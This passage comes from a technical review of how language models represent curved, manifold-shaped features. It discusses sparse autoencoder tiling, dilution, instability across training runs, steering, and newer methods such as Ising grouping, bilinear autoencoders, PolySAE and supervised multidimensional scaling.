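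Both probes learn from sentences whose trees are already known, and neither tests whether the model uses the tree.

### Graphs learned from the prompt

Models can also arrange words according to a structure that exists only in the prompt. Park and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, assigned unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" to the points of a square grid, a ring or a hexagonal grid. The prompt listed the words visited on a random walk, which moved from one point to a neighbouring point at each step. To continue the list, the model had to name a neighbour of the last word.

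*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) describes how to measure whether the activations come to match the graph. The researchers average each word's activations over the last 50 tokens, then add up the squared distances between neighbours:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², over all linked words i and j

If the model is learning the layout, E should fall as the walk gets longer, and distances between activations should correlate more strongly with distances on the graph. For some models and graphs, the match improved early in the walk and then got worse.

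A matching layout does not prove that the model has inferred the graph. If attention adds some of the previous word's vector to each word's vector, the vectors of neighbours will become more similar, because neighbours often follow one another in the walk. Over many steps, this alone could produce a map of the grid, much as co-occurrence in text produces the ring of months.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tested the simpler possibility that models only copy transitions they have already seen. When they mixed walks from two graphs in intermediate proportions, the activations contained both layouts at once, in perpendicular subspaces. Inserting late-layer activations from one run into another transferred almost all of the preference for one graph. They concluded that models probably both infer the structure and copy earlier transitions.

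Even when a layout has formed, a model may be unable to use it for anything else. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* tests this by putting an instruction between the walk and the point where the model must name a valid neighbour. The models had difficulty applying what they had learned from the walk.

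## What sparse autoencoders do with a curved feature

Because each latent has one fixed direction, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to use several latents to cover a curved feature. How many it uses depends on both the SAE and the language model.

### One circle, many latents

Suppose the values of a feature are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and an SAE with n evenly spaced directions can use only one latent for each point. The best approximation to a point at angle φ from the nearest direction is its projection onto that direction, which has length cos φ. The remainder has length sin φ, so the squared error is sin² φ. The angle φ is at most π/n (180/n degrees), and averaging over that range gives

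mean squared error = 1/2 − n sin(2π/n) / (4π)

| Latents (n) | Angle between neighbours | Mean squared error, one latent active | Average total strength for a perfect reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 0.18 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 45° | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 0.013 | 1.01 |
| 32 | 11.25° | 0.003 | 1.003 |

When the number of latents n is large, the error is about 3.3/n², so doubling n divides the error by four. The error never reaches zero, so a sparse autoencoder can use many latents to represent one circle.

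An SAE that can use two latents at once needs only four to reconstruct the circle perfectly. Strengths cannot be negative, so each of two perpendicular axes needs one latent for each direction. Adding more latents still lowers the sparsity penalty. For a point halfway between two axes, the four-latent code needs two strengths of 0.71, a total of 1.41, while a latent pointing directly at it needs a strength of only 1. The last column of the table gives the average total strength for n latents, n tan(π/n)/π, when the strengths are the best possible.

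Dorrell (2026) shows in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that if the dictionary is wide enough, there is an optimal solution in which every ray of data has its own latent. A ray contains all the points in one direction from the bias, a constant vector that the SAE adds to every reconstruction. Dorrell also shows that if the penalty is 2λ times the total strength, another latent can lower the loss only if the reconstruction of some point is off by more than λ. On a circle evenly covered by n latents, the error between two neighbouring latents is λ/cos(π/n), which is always more than λ. With 16 latents it is 1.02λ, so a seventeenth would still help, but very little. This analysis allows the strengths to take any values, whereas a real SAE has to compute them with its encoder.

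SAEs also split categories, so a cluster of similar latents does not prove that there is a curve. Dorrell shows that if a "labrador" feature is active only when "dog" is, an optimal dictionary replaces the two with mutually exclusive categories, such as labradors and all other dogs.

### How common curves can crowd out rare features

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as the number of latents grew, until there were dozens. They were concerned that an SAE might use its latents to represent common curves instead of rare features.

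Their model assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that the features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The total loss is then a sum over features:

loss = Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

Here pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of latents it gets, and Lᵢ is the remaining loss when it occurs. Training amounts to dividing N latents among the features. A simple on-or-off feature needs only one latent, so if all features were like this, the SAE would learn the N most common ones. On a manifold, the loss falls gradually as latents are added, so giving a common manifold another latent can reduce the total loss more than giving a rare feature its first.

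To see how this changes with size, Michaud and colleagues assume two power laws. The frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β. The best division of latents then depends on which exponent is larger:

- If α is less than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to N.
- If β is less than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

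With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only five times as many features. In one simulation with α = 0.5 and a much smaller β, a single manifold competed for latents with on-or-off features. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features and used nearly all its other latents on the manifold.

A circle is less of a problem than this suggests. Its error falls as 1/n², so β is 2. If a circle were the most common feature and α were 0.5, an SAE with a million latents would do best to use about 1,900 of them on it, which is a lot for one circle but only 0.2% of the dictionary. Covering a higher-dimensional manifold more finely takes many more latents. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents.

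### Are real SAEs affected?

Michaud and colleagues leave this question open because they know neither exponent for real models. They suggest that α could be between 0.07 and 0.34, based on how quickly language models improve with size. This assumes features correspond to the units of skill or knowledge that a growing model acquires. They also derived an α of 0.5 to 0.7 from how often latents are active in Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs published by Google. That range doesn't follow from their formula, because the frequencies they measured fall as i^−0.57 and i^−0.74, which would make α negative. If features followed the same pattern, no positive β would cause a problem. But latents may not correspond one-to-one with features, so this is not strong evidence that the problem doesn't occur.

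They are optimistic mainly because of their results on circles and spheres of varying radius. When the radius varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle. A varying radius may be the more realistic case, since Engels and colleagues found that the radius of GPT-2's weekday ring varies with how strongly the feature is active.

But the plateau may come from the encoder. A latent in these SAEs uses a threshold to cover a narrow arc. If it is active when its dot product with the input exceeds 0.9, it covers 26 degrees on either side at radius 1, but 63 degrees at radius 2 and nothing at radius 0.5. No fixed threshold gives the same arc at every radius. Dorrell's ideal dictionary avoids this problem because all the points on a ray share a latent. TopK SAEs can also avoid it, because they keep only the k most active latents and so compare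 latents with one another. Michaud and colleagues tested only designs with fixed thresholds.

They also checked whether latents in real SAEs are crowded together, as they would be if many of them covered one small manifold. In Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had a very close neighbour. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one SAE they examined, those neighbours were never active in over 250 million tokens. This is evidence against extreme crowding, but it doesn't rule out moderate tiling, because 16 latents evenly spaced around a circle have a cosine similarity of only 0.92 to their nearest neighbours.

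### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues asked what it would mean for an SAE to represent a manifold well. They model an activation as an additive mixture of manifolds:

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), over the few manifolds active on this input

Here mᵢ is a point on manifold i, such as Monday on the ring of weekdays, and fᵢ places it in the activation space. The important quantity for the SAE is k, the number of dimensions of the flat space that contains the manifold. A circle has k = 2, although a single angle specifies a point on it.

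An SAE captures a manifold if one fixed group S of at most k latents reconstructs every point on it to within a small error ε:

‖x − Σ zⱼDⱼ‖ ≤ ε, summing over the latents j in S

Here zⱼ is the strength of latent j and Dⱼ is its direction. Bhalla and colleagues contrast this with two kinds of tiling, in which the SAE uses many more than k latents.

| Regime | Latents for the whole manifold | Latents active at one point |
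|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | About k | The whole group |
| Shattering | Many more than k | One or very few, each with its own stretch |
| Dilution | Many more than k | Several, in groups that overlap and change along the manifold |

They prove that capture is possible under three conditions:

- The dictionary contains k latents whose directions span exactly the manifold's flat space.
- The cosine similarity of any two latents in the dictionary is between −1/(2k − 1) and 1/(2k − 1).
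- The SAE reconstructs every point on the manifold with an error of at most ε.

An idealised procedure for choosing the strengths, orthogonal matching pursuit, then captures the manifold with an error of at most a constant times ε. It replaces the SAE's encoder and picks latents one by one.

The theorem assumes that the right latents already exist and doesn't show that training would find them. Its conditions are also hard for an ordinary SAE to meet. For a circle, the cosine between any two latents must stay below one third in absolute value, but neighbouring latents have a cosine of 0.71 when eight are evenly spaced around it. The theorem also excludes the perfect four-latent solution, because its opposite directions have a cosine of −1. Without negative strengths, an SAE needs at least three latents to cover a circle centred on its bias, and any three directions in a plane include a pair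 that exceeds the limit. The idealised procedure avoids this problem because it can use negative strengths.

### A test with 48 known shapes

To see which regime SAEs reach in practice, Bhalla and colleagues built a dataset from eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They made six versions of each and placed all 48 at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these sums and varied the number of active latents from 3 to 25.

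For each shape, the researchers selected the latents whose directions best explained its contribution, set all others to zero, and measured how much of the variance remained. Reconstruction from about k latents was best when the SAE had around four active latents. With very few active latents, the SAEs shattered the shapes across unrelated groups of latents. With many, they diluted the shapes by activating several redundant latents at every point.

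The peak probably doesn't represent perfect capture. The shapes need 2.6 dimensions each on average, so four of them need about ten latents at once, and four active latents provide only one per shape. The test is also easier than working with a language model in one respect. All 48 shapes together need 126 dimensions, just under the 128 available, so there is no superposition as Bhalla and colleagues define it, which begins when the total exceeds the size of the space.

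### Nine concepts in Llama 3.1 8B

For the test on a real model, Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They compared five designs:

- **Standard:** a penalty on the total strength.
- **JumpReLU:** a learned threshold for each latent.
- **TopK:** only the k most active latents for each activation.
- **BatchTopK:** the same limit, averaged over a batch of activations.
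- **Matryoshka:** nested dictionaries of increasing size.

The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and the analysis covered the 16 of 25 that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations. The concepts included ages, temperatures, colours, places, weekdays and years.

None of the designs reached compact capture on average. The variance explained kept rising as latents were added to the selected group, and it levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the manifold's dimension. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds. Part of the excess is unavoidable, because latents cannot have negative strengths and so can need up to 2k directions. The prompts may also contribute. The weekday prompts included a time of day, which Gupta and colleagues found that Llama represents mostly outside the plane of the ring. Latents for the time would make the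 weekday manifold seem more diluted than it is. The reported curve also averages over all the concepts and designs, so it could hide a simple manifold that some SAE captured well.

In the test on 199 years, most of the SAEs had latents that respond to the last digit, and so are active every ten years, along with latents that carry information about the decade. For 1987, one latent might respond to years ending in 7 and another to the 1980s. About 30 such latents could distinguish all 199 years, whereas one latent per year would require 199. The latents' activity rises and falls smoothly along the manifold, and their ranges overlap. Bhalla and colleagues compare this with place cells in the brain, each of which is active when an animal is in a particular area.

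The tokenizer may explain some of this pattern. Llama 3 splits 1987 into "198" and "7", and the researchers recorded the activation at the last token, so a last-digit latent may respond to the token "7" as much as to the year.

For weekdays, by contrast, different latents were the most active for different days when the researchers sampled points around the ring. TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, while standard SAEs divided it with flat boundaries. A separate latent for each day may be a reasonable description, given Gupta and colleagues' evidence that Llama treats weekdays as seven separate states.

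### Why dictionaries change between training runs

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting weights often learn different latents. Bhalla and colleagues argue that manifolds make this likely. On a circle, rotating all the latents by the same angle leaves the average error unchanged, so training does not favor any one of these arrangements.

They support this by comparing different SAEs for Llama. The latents' directions matched poorly across SAEs, and so did their activity on random text. But on points from a single manifold, such as the years, the SAEs arranged the points in much the same way. Some of this agreement is expected, because all the SAEs reconstruct the same activations fairly well.

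Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents from different runs still spanned similar subspaces, which fits the idea that each run divides up the same region differently.

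However, simple circles cannot explain these unstable latents. If at least four latents are evenly spaced around a circle, every direction in the plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, which means a cosine similarity of at least 0.71. A rotated set would therefore always count as a match. The unstable latents also occupy a large subspace, about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions by Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Many unstable latents respond to word fragments or punctuation rather than to values on a scale. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that this mechanism causes every unstable latent.

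Instability also depends on the SAE's design. On the same GPT-2 activations, a standard SAE with a similar number of active latents had only 0.3% unstable latents, though its reconstructions were less accurate. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the instability to the encoder and decoder learning separate directions, and reports that a change in training makes SAEs more consistent.

Larger dictionaries are usually less stable. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of latents that matched between two runs fell from 92% with 512 latents to 55% with 32,768. Finer tiling could produce this trend, but the largest SAEs also had twice as many active latents, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that TopK SAEs become less stable with more active latents.

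### Steering with one latent

The circle also shows why changing a single latent can be a poor way to change a value. Suppose we want to move a value from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Adding the second direction with a strength of 1 gives (1, 1), which is only halfway to the intended angle and 1.41 times as far from the centre. With a strength of 10, the angle is 84 of the intended 90 degrees, but the point is ten times too far out. To stay on the circle, the intervention also has to remove the old value. Bhalla and colleagues offer this as an explanation for brittle steering, but they steered between average activations and did not compare the results with steering single latents.

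Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured how strongly they had to add a latent's direction to make a model refuse 10 percentage points more requests. More crowded latents tended to need less strength, which seems to conflict with the idea that they are fragments of a larger feature and therefore weak. The rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.55 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and weaker but still negative in Llama 3.1 8B. Khan and colleagues suggest that pushing along one latent also pushes along its neighbours, which often promote the same behaviour.

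Both results can be true because the tasks differ. Increasing refusals only requires a push towards a general behaviour, so any latent in the right region may help. Changing Monday to Thursday requires reaching a particular point on the ring, so pushing towards several neighbouring days at once would be a disadvantage. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, where harm from leaving the manifold would be most likely to appear.

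Steering with more of a group of latents brings modest improvements. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) modifies steering methods that already combine many latents, replacing some of the selected latents with close neighbours of the highest-scoring ones. Average success rates rose by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points across all 24 combinations of model, method and task. The tasks, such as making text more positive or less toxic, did not involve moving to a particular value on a known manifold, so the gains don't show how well a complete group would steer along a curve.

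### Labels for parts of a scale

An automatic label for a latent that covers only part of a manifold can sound right and still miss the larger structure, as many labels for the character-count latents did. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives two examples from Llama's temperature manifold. The latents are labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments", with no indication that they belong to one scale.

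A plausible label is also weak evidence that a latent corresponds to anything the model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights could still get high scores for their labels. Good reconstruction isn't conclusive either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with some components fixed at random values did as well as fully trained SAEs on standard measures.

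### Reading latents in groups

Bhalla and colleagues defend SAEs by arguing that many of these failures come from reading latents one at a time. An SAE that reconstructs activations accurately must preserve their geometry somewhere in its latents. In Llama, adding the contributions of more and more latents rebuilds each curve as a series of nearly straight pieces. Goodfire therefore regards SAEs as useful as long as people remember that one latent may show only part of a manifold.

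Accurate reconstruction does not by itself make an SAE useful, however, since a plain copy of the activations would preserve the geometry perfectly and explain nothing. An SAE helps only if its latents are easier to understand than the original vector, and for a diluted manifold that requires knowing which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues call finding these groups after training "a workaround, not a solution", because latents that respond to several things make the boundaries between groups unclear. In tests on artificial data, *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) found that such grouping became less accurate when different concepts tended to occur together, as they do in ordinary text.

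The reconstruction is also incomplete. An SAE that explains 85% of the variance over general text may lose small bends in a particular manifold, and those bends can be what separates neighbouring values. Reading latents in groups does not address the concern raised by Michaud and colleagues either. If common manifolds occupy latents that would otherwise have represented rare features, those features are missing from the dictionary, and grouping the remaining latents will not recover them.

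## Methods that look for curved or product-shaped features

Ordinary SAEs spread a curved feature across many latents. Researchers address this by grouping those latents back together, redesigning the autoencoder, or starting from a shape they expect to find. The table shows whether each method can find a shape that nobody proposed beforehand, which interventions have tested its results, and the largest language model it has been used on.

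| Method | Can reveal an unproposed shape? | Intervention | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ising grouping of latents | Yes | Steering, but only along known shapes | 8 billion parameters |
| Bilinear autoencoders | Yes | None | 1 billion |
| PolySAE | Combinations of latents, not curves | Steering, but without the product terms | 2 billion |
| Supervised multi-dimensional scaling | No | Noise, in a 3-billion-parameter model | 70 billion |
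| Training toward a target shape | No | Copying the trained shape into the original model | 8 billion |

### Grouping latents by when they are active

Engels and colleagues found the weekday ring by grouping latents with similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues group latents by when they are active instead. They record only whether each latent i is on (sᵢ = 1) or off (sᵢ = −1) for a given token, then fit a pairwise Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

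p(s) ∝ exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

The term hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is on overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between latents i and j, given the states of all the others. It is positive if they tend to be on together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if neither gives further information about the other. For example, latents for "goal" and "referee" may be on together only because both respond to football articles. If a third latent detects football, the coupling between the first two can be zero.

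With only two latents, the coupling has a simple formula:

J = ¼ ln(P_both · P_neither / (P_first only · P_second only))

If each latent is on for 10% of tokens and both are on for 0.1%, J is about −0.63. Unrelated latents would be on together for 1% of tokens, so these two tend to exclude each other.

Couplings between latents are positive if the same few latents cover the whole manifold, negative if each latent covers its own stretch, and mixed if the SAE dilutes the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues therefore look for groups of latents with strong couplings of either sign, then check that the activity within each group has only a few dimensions.

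To compare this with other measures, they took the three most relevant latents for each of three known manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B (colours, weekdays and temperature). The couplings clearly separated the three groups, but the cosine similarity of the latents' directions did not. Latents for the same manifold can point in very different directions, since two that span the plane of a ring can be at right angles, and others may represent distant parts of a curve. A simpler measure, the probability that one latent is on when another is, worked about as well as the couplings. The test covered only nine latents, and its results favour joint activity over direction but give little reason to prefer the Ising model.

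On a full SAE with 32,768 latents, the method recovered manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a previously undescribed manifold that represents the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues did not steer along this manifold, so it is not known whether Llama uses it.

The method is hard to apply to rare latents. This SAE has about 64 latents on at a time, so the average latent is on for 0.2% of tokens, and two unrelated latents would coincide on only about four tokens in a million. Without a very large sample, mutually exclusive latents look much like unrelated ones. Diluted manifolds are also hard to recover because their mixed couplings do not form clear groups, and Bhalla and colleagues think most manifolds in current SAEs are diluted.

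### Latents that respond to a whole plane

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, try to find the groups during training. An ordinary latent starts from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. A latent in a bilinear autoencoder is a weighted sum of products of two coordinates:

zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx = Σ Wᵢ[a, b] · x_a · x_b

This is quadratic in the activation x but linear in X = xxᵀ, the grid of all products of two coordinates. The autoencoder reconstructs this grid instead of x:

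X̂ = Σ zᵢWᵢ

For example, suppose W has a 1 in the first two diagonal places and zeros elsewhere. Then z = x₁² + x₂², the squared distance from the origin in the plane of the first two coordinates. Every point on a ring of radius 2 gives z = 4, so if the seven weekdays lie on that ring, a single latent responds equally to all of them and does not indicate which day it is. To identify the day, a researcher calculates the plane from W and projects activations onto it. A latent can also have negative weights, as in x₁² − x₂², so that it responds to one property in the absence of another.

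Using products discards the overall sign, because x and −x have the same products. If an activation consisted only of a circle of period 10 centred on the origin, the autoencoder could not distinguish 2 from 7, which are opposite points on the circle. Off-centre circles do not have this problem. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) reports one such circle for the first digits of years.

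Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues compared three versions, each with 8,192 latents, on Qwen 3.5 0.8B:

- **Atomic:** each latent is a single squared dot product, (w · x)².
- **Composite:** each latent combines a few such squares from a shared list, about 16 on average.
- **Quadratic:** latents can combine any number of them.

In every layer tested, the quadratic version had the lowest reconstruction error and the atomic version the highest. In most layers, the bilinear autoencoders also reconstructed the products better than an ordinary SAE with 32 active latents. But a bilinear autoencoder has no such limit on how many latents are active, so the comparison is not at equal sparsity.

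The grid X would have over a million entries for a model with 1,024 coordinates. The researchers avoid building it by expanding the squared error:

‖X̂ − X‖² = zᵀKz − 2‖z‖² + ‖x‖⁴

Here Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of Wᵢ and Wⱼ, each treated as a long list of numbers. Memory use is similar to an ordinary SAE's, but computing time grows with the square of the number of latents. This may be a serious obstacle for the large dictionaries that researchers use on bigger models.

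Five dimensions were enough to describe most composite latents, but most quadratic latents used nearly all the available dimensions, which makes them harder to interpret. One composite latent places the "de" in names such as Catherine de' Medici between the English "of" and unrelated uses of "de". Another is positive or negative depending on whether "in" comes before a time or a place. The researchers chose these examples by hand.

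They also compared autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties. Individual latents agreed by only 15% to 50%, but the subspaces they spanned agreed by over 90% when the penalties were similar. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary SAEs, so quadratic latents do not remove this instability.

### Products of latents

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the encoder of an ordinary SAE and change only the decoder, which adds terms for pairs and triples of latents:

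x̂ = b + Σ zᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ zᵢzⱼzₖcᵢⱼₖ

In one example, a "star" latent and a "coffee" latent are both active at the word "Starbucks". If their strengths are 2 and 3, the linear part adds twice the star direction and three times the coffee direction. The product term adds a third direction with strength 2 × 3 = 6, which can represent the brand. This term is zero if either latent is off.

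The 16,384 latents form 134 million pairs, too many to give each its own vector. PolySAE therefore combines the latents into a small number of shared signals (64 in GPT-2 Small), then squares and cubes those signals. This increases the parameter count by about 3%.

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with three designs of ordinary SAE on four language models. To measure how clearly single latents represent a concept, they used the best latent for each of six classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or topic. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, across the three designs.

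| Model | Ordinary SAE | PolySAE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 11.7 |
| Pythia 410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 9.5 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 8.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 3.3 |

The gain is smallest for the largest model, so it may not persist at larger scales. Reconstruction did not improve with PolySAE, as the error was slightly higher in seven of the 12 comparisons and lower in three. An ordinary SAE is a PolySAE with λ₂ and λ₃ set to zero, so the extra terms should have reduced the error if products were an important part of how these models build their activations. PolySAE seems to produce more useful latents, but this is weak evidence that the models themselves multiply features.

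The strength of a pair's product term was almost uncorrelated (0.06) with how often the two latents were active together, so the terms do not simply reflect common combinations. GPT-4o mini rated 70,000 of the stronger pairs for how well the combination matched its two parts, and 12% scored above 0.9.

In the steering experiment, the researchers added the two latents' ordinary directions, aᵢ + aⱼ, to GPT-2's activations for each of 27 combined concepts. This moved the intended word up the model's ranking in 71% of the prompts, and it worked better than the equivalent directions from an ordinary SAE for 21 of the concepts. The result shows that PolySAE's linear directions are useful, but it does not test the products, because the vectors bᵢⱼ were not used.

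Product terms also cannot bind words to roles by themselves. Suppose latents for "dog", "man", "subject" and "object" are active with equal strength for "dog bites man". The same four would be active for "man bites dog", so the decoder would compute the same products for both. The encoder would still need separate latents for "dog as subject" and "dog as object", as in an ordinary SAE.

### Testing a proposed shape

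Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, begin with a list of candidate shapes. A researcher labels each activation with a value, such as a date, and defines the distance d that any two values should have if the shape is right. The method then looks for a linear map W that reproduces those distances by minimising

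Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

The structural probe for syntax trees uses the same idea, with distances in a tree. For a circle, if δ is the gap between two dates as a fraction of a year,

d = 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ))

On a circle of radius 1, dates half a year apart are at distance 2, while 31 December and 1 January almost coincide. On a line, those two dates would be at opposite ends. The score for each shape is the mismatch between actual and proposed distances on activations that were not used to fit W.

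Tiblias and colleagues tested seven shapes on prompts about three people, such as when each of them took a bus. The table shows the best shape in five instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 70 billion parameters.

| Values | Question | Best shape |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Who was first? | Circle in all five |
| Dates | Who was born in a given season? | Separate clusters in all five |
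| Times of day | Who was last? | Circle in four, semicircle in one |
| Years of historical events | Who is the oldest? | Semicircle in all five |
| Durations | Whose workshop ends first? | Logarithmic line in all five |
| Frequencies | Who does it more often? | Logarithmic line in all five |

So the same kind of information about dates can take different shapes depending on the question. The logarithmic lines agree with the compressed number lines that AlQuabeh and colleagues found, but Tiblias and colleagues caution that the durations and frequencies in their prompts were also spaced logarithmically. In a separate test on cities, a sphere fitted better than a flat map in all three models.

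Different shapes often had similar scores, and the researchers had to resample the data 500 times to clearly identify the best shape for each task. They suggest that a model may hold several valid arrangements at once. They also acknowledge that the method can only compare the shapes on its list, so it selects the best of those even if the true shape is missing.

A good fit also doesn't mean the model can use the shape. Qwen 2.5 3B had the best-fitting season clusters of the five models but answered only 26% of the season questions correctly, below the 33% expected from guessing among three names. Llama 3.1 70B had the worst-fitting clusters and answered 83% correctly. But across tasks in the three Llama models that performed above chance, better fits correlated with higher accuracy (rank correlation 0.51).

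To test causality, the researchers added random noise to Llama 3.2 3B's first layer at the date. Noise within the two dimensions the method found lowered accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that the model needs those two dimensions, but not what shape the dates form in them.

### Training a model toward a shape

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (November 2026) uses a known shape to improve a model. The researchers trained a small set of added weights in Llama 3.1 8B without telling it the right answers. The training loss depended only on activations at one layer:

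loss = average over v of ‖μ̂_v − μ_v‖² / r₀² + λ(σ/σ₀ − τ)²

Here μ̂_v is the model's average activation for the value v within the chosen planes, and μ_v is that value's position on the ideal shape. The constant r₀ sets the scale. The second term pushes the ratio σ/σ₀ towards a chosen value τ, where σ is the new scatter of individual activations around their averages and σ₀ is the original scatter.

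For questions such as "What month is four months after June?", the targets at layer 18 were circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, with one set for the starting month and another for the offset. On the starting month's circle of period 5, for example, August (month 8) had the same target as March (month 3). The loss did not include the sum or the month in the answer.

The researchers trained on questions whose month number and offset added up to at most 24, then tested totals up to 96. Training toward the circles raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, compared with 71.9% after ordinary training on the right answers. Ordinary training helped most on totals up to 36, and training toward the circles gave similar improvements. Training toward a helix nearly halved Llama's line-breaking error.

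The month result supports the idea that Llama adds months with decimal circles, but sharper circles alone do not explain the improvement. When the researchers copied the trained model's activations within the eight target planes into the original model, accuracy rose only to 37.3%. They recovered most of the gain by copying activations along the 16 directions in which the two models differed most. Training toward the circles must therefore have changed something else that the model uses. It may also have improved other copies of the numbers, since Yudin found similar circles outside the directions that the usual probes read.

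To use this method, a researcher must already know the shape, the layer and the relevant directions. For the months of the year, that information came from detailed causal experiments by Feucht and colleagues. A manifold found by grouping latents, such as the one for scientific uncertainty, would need similar experiments before it could serve as a training target.
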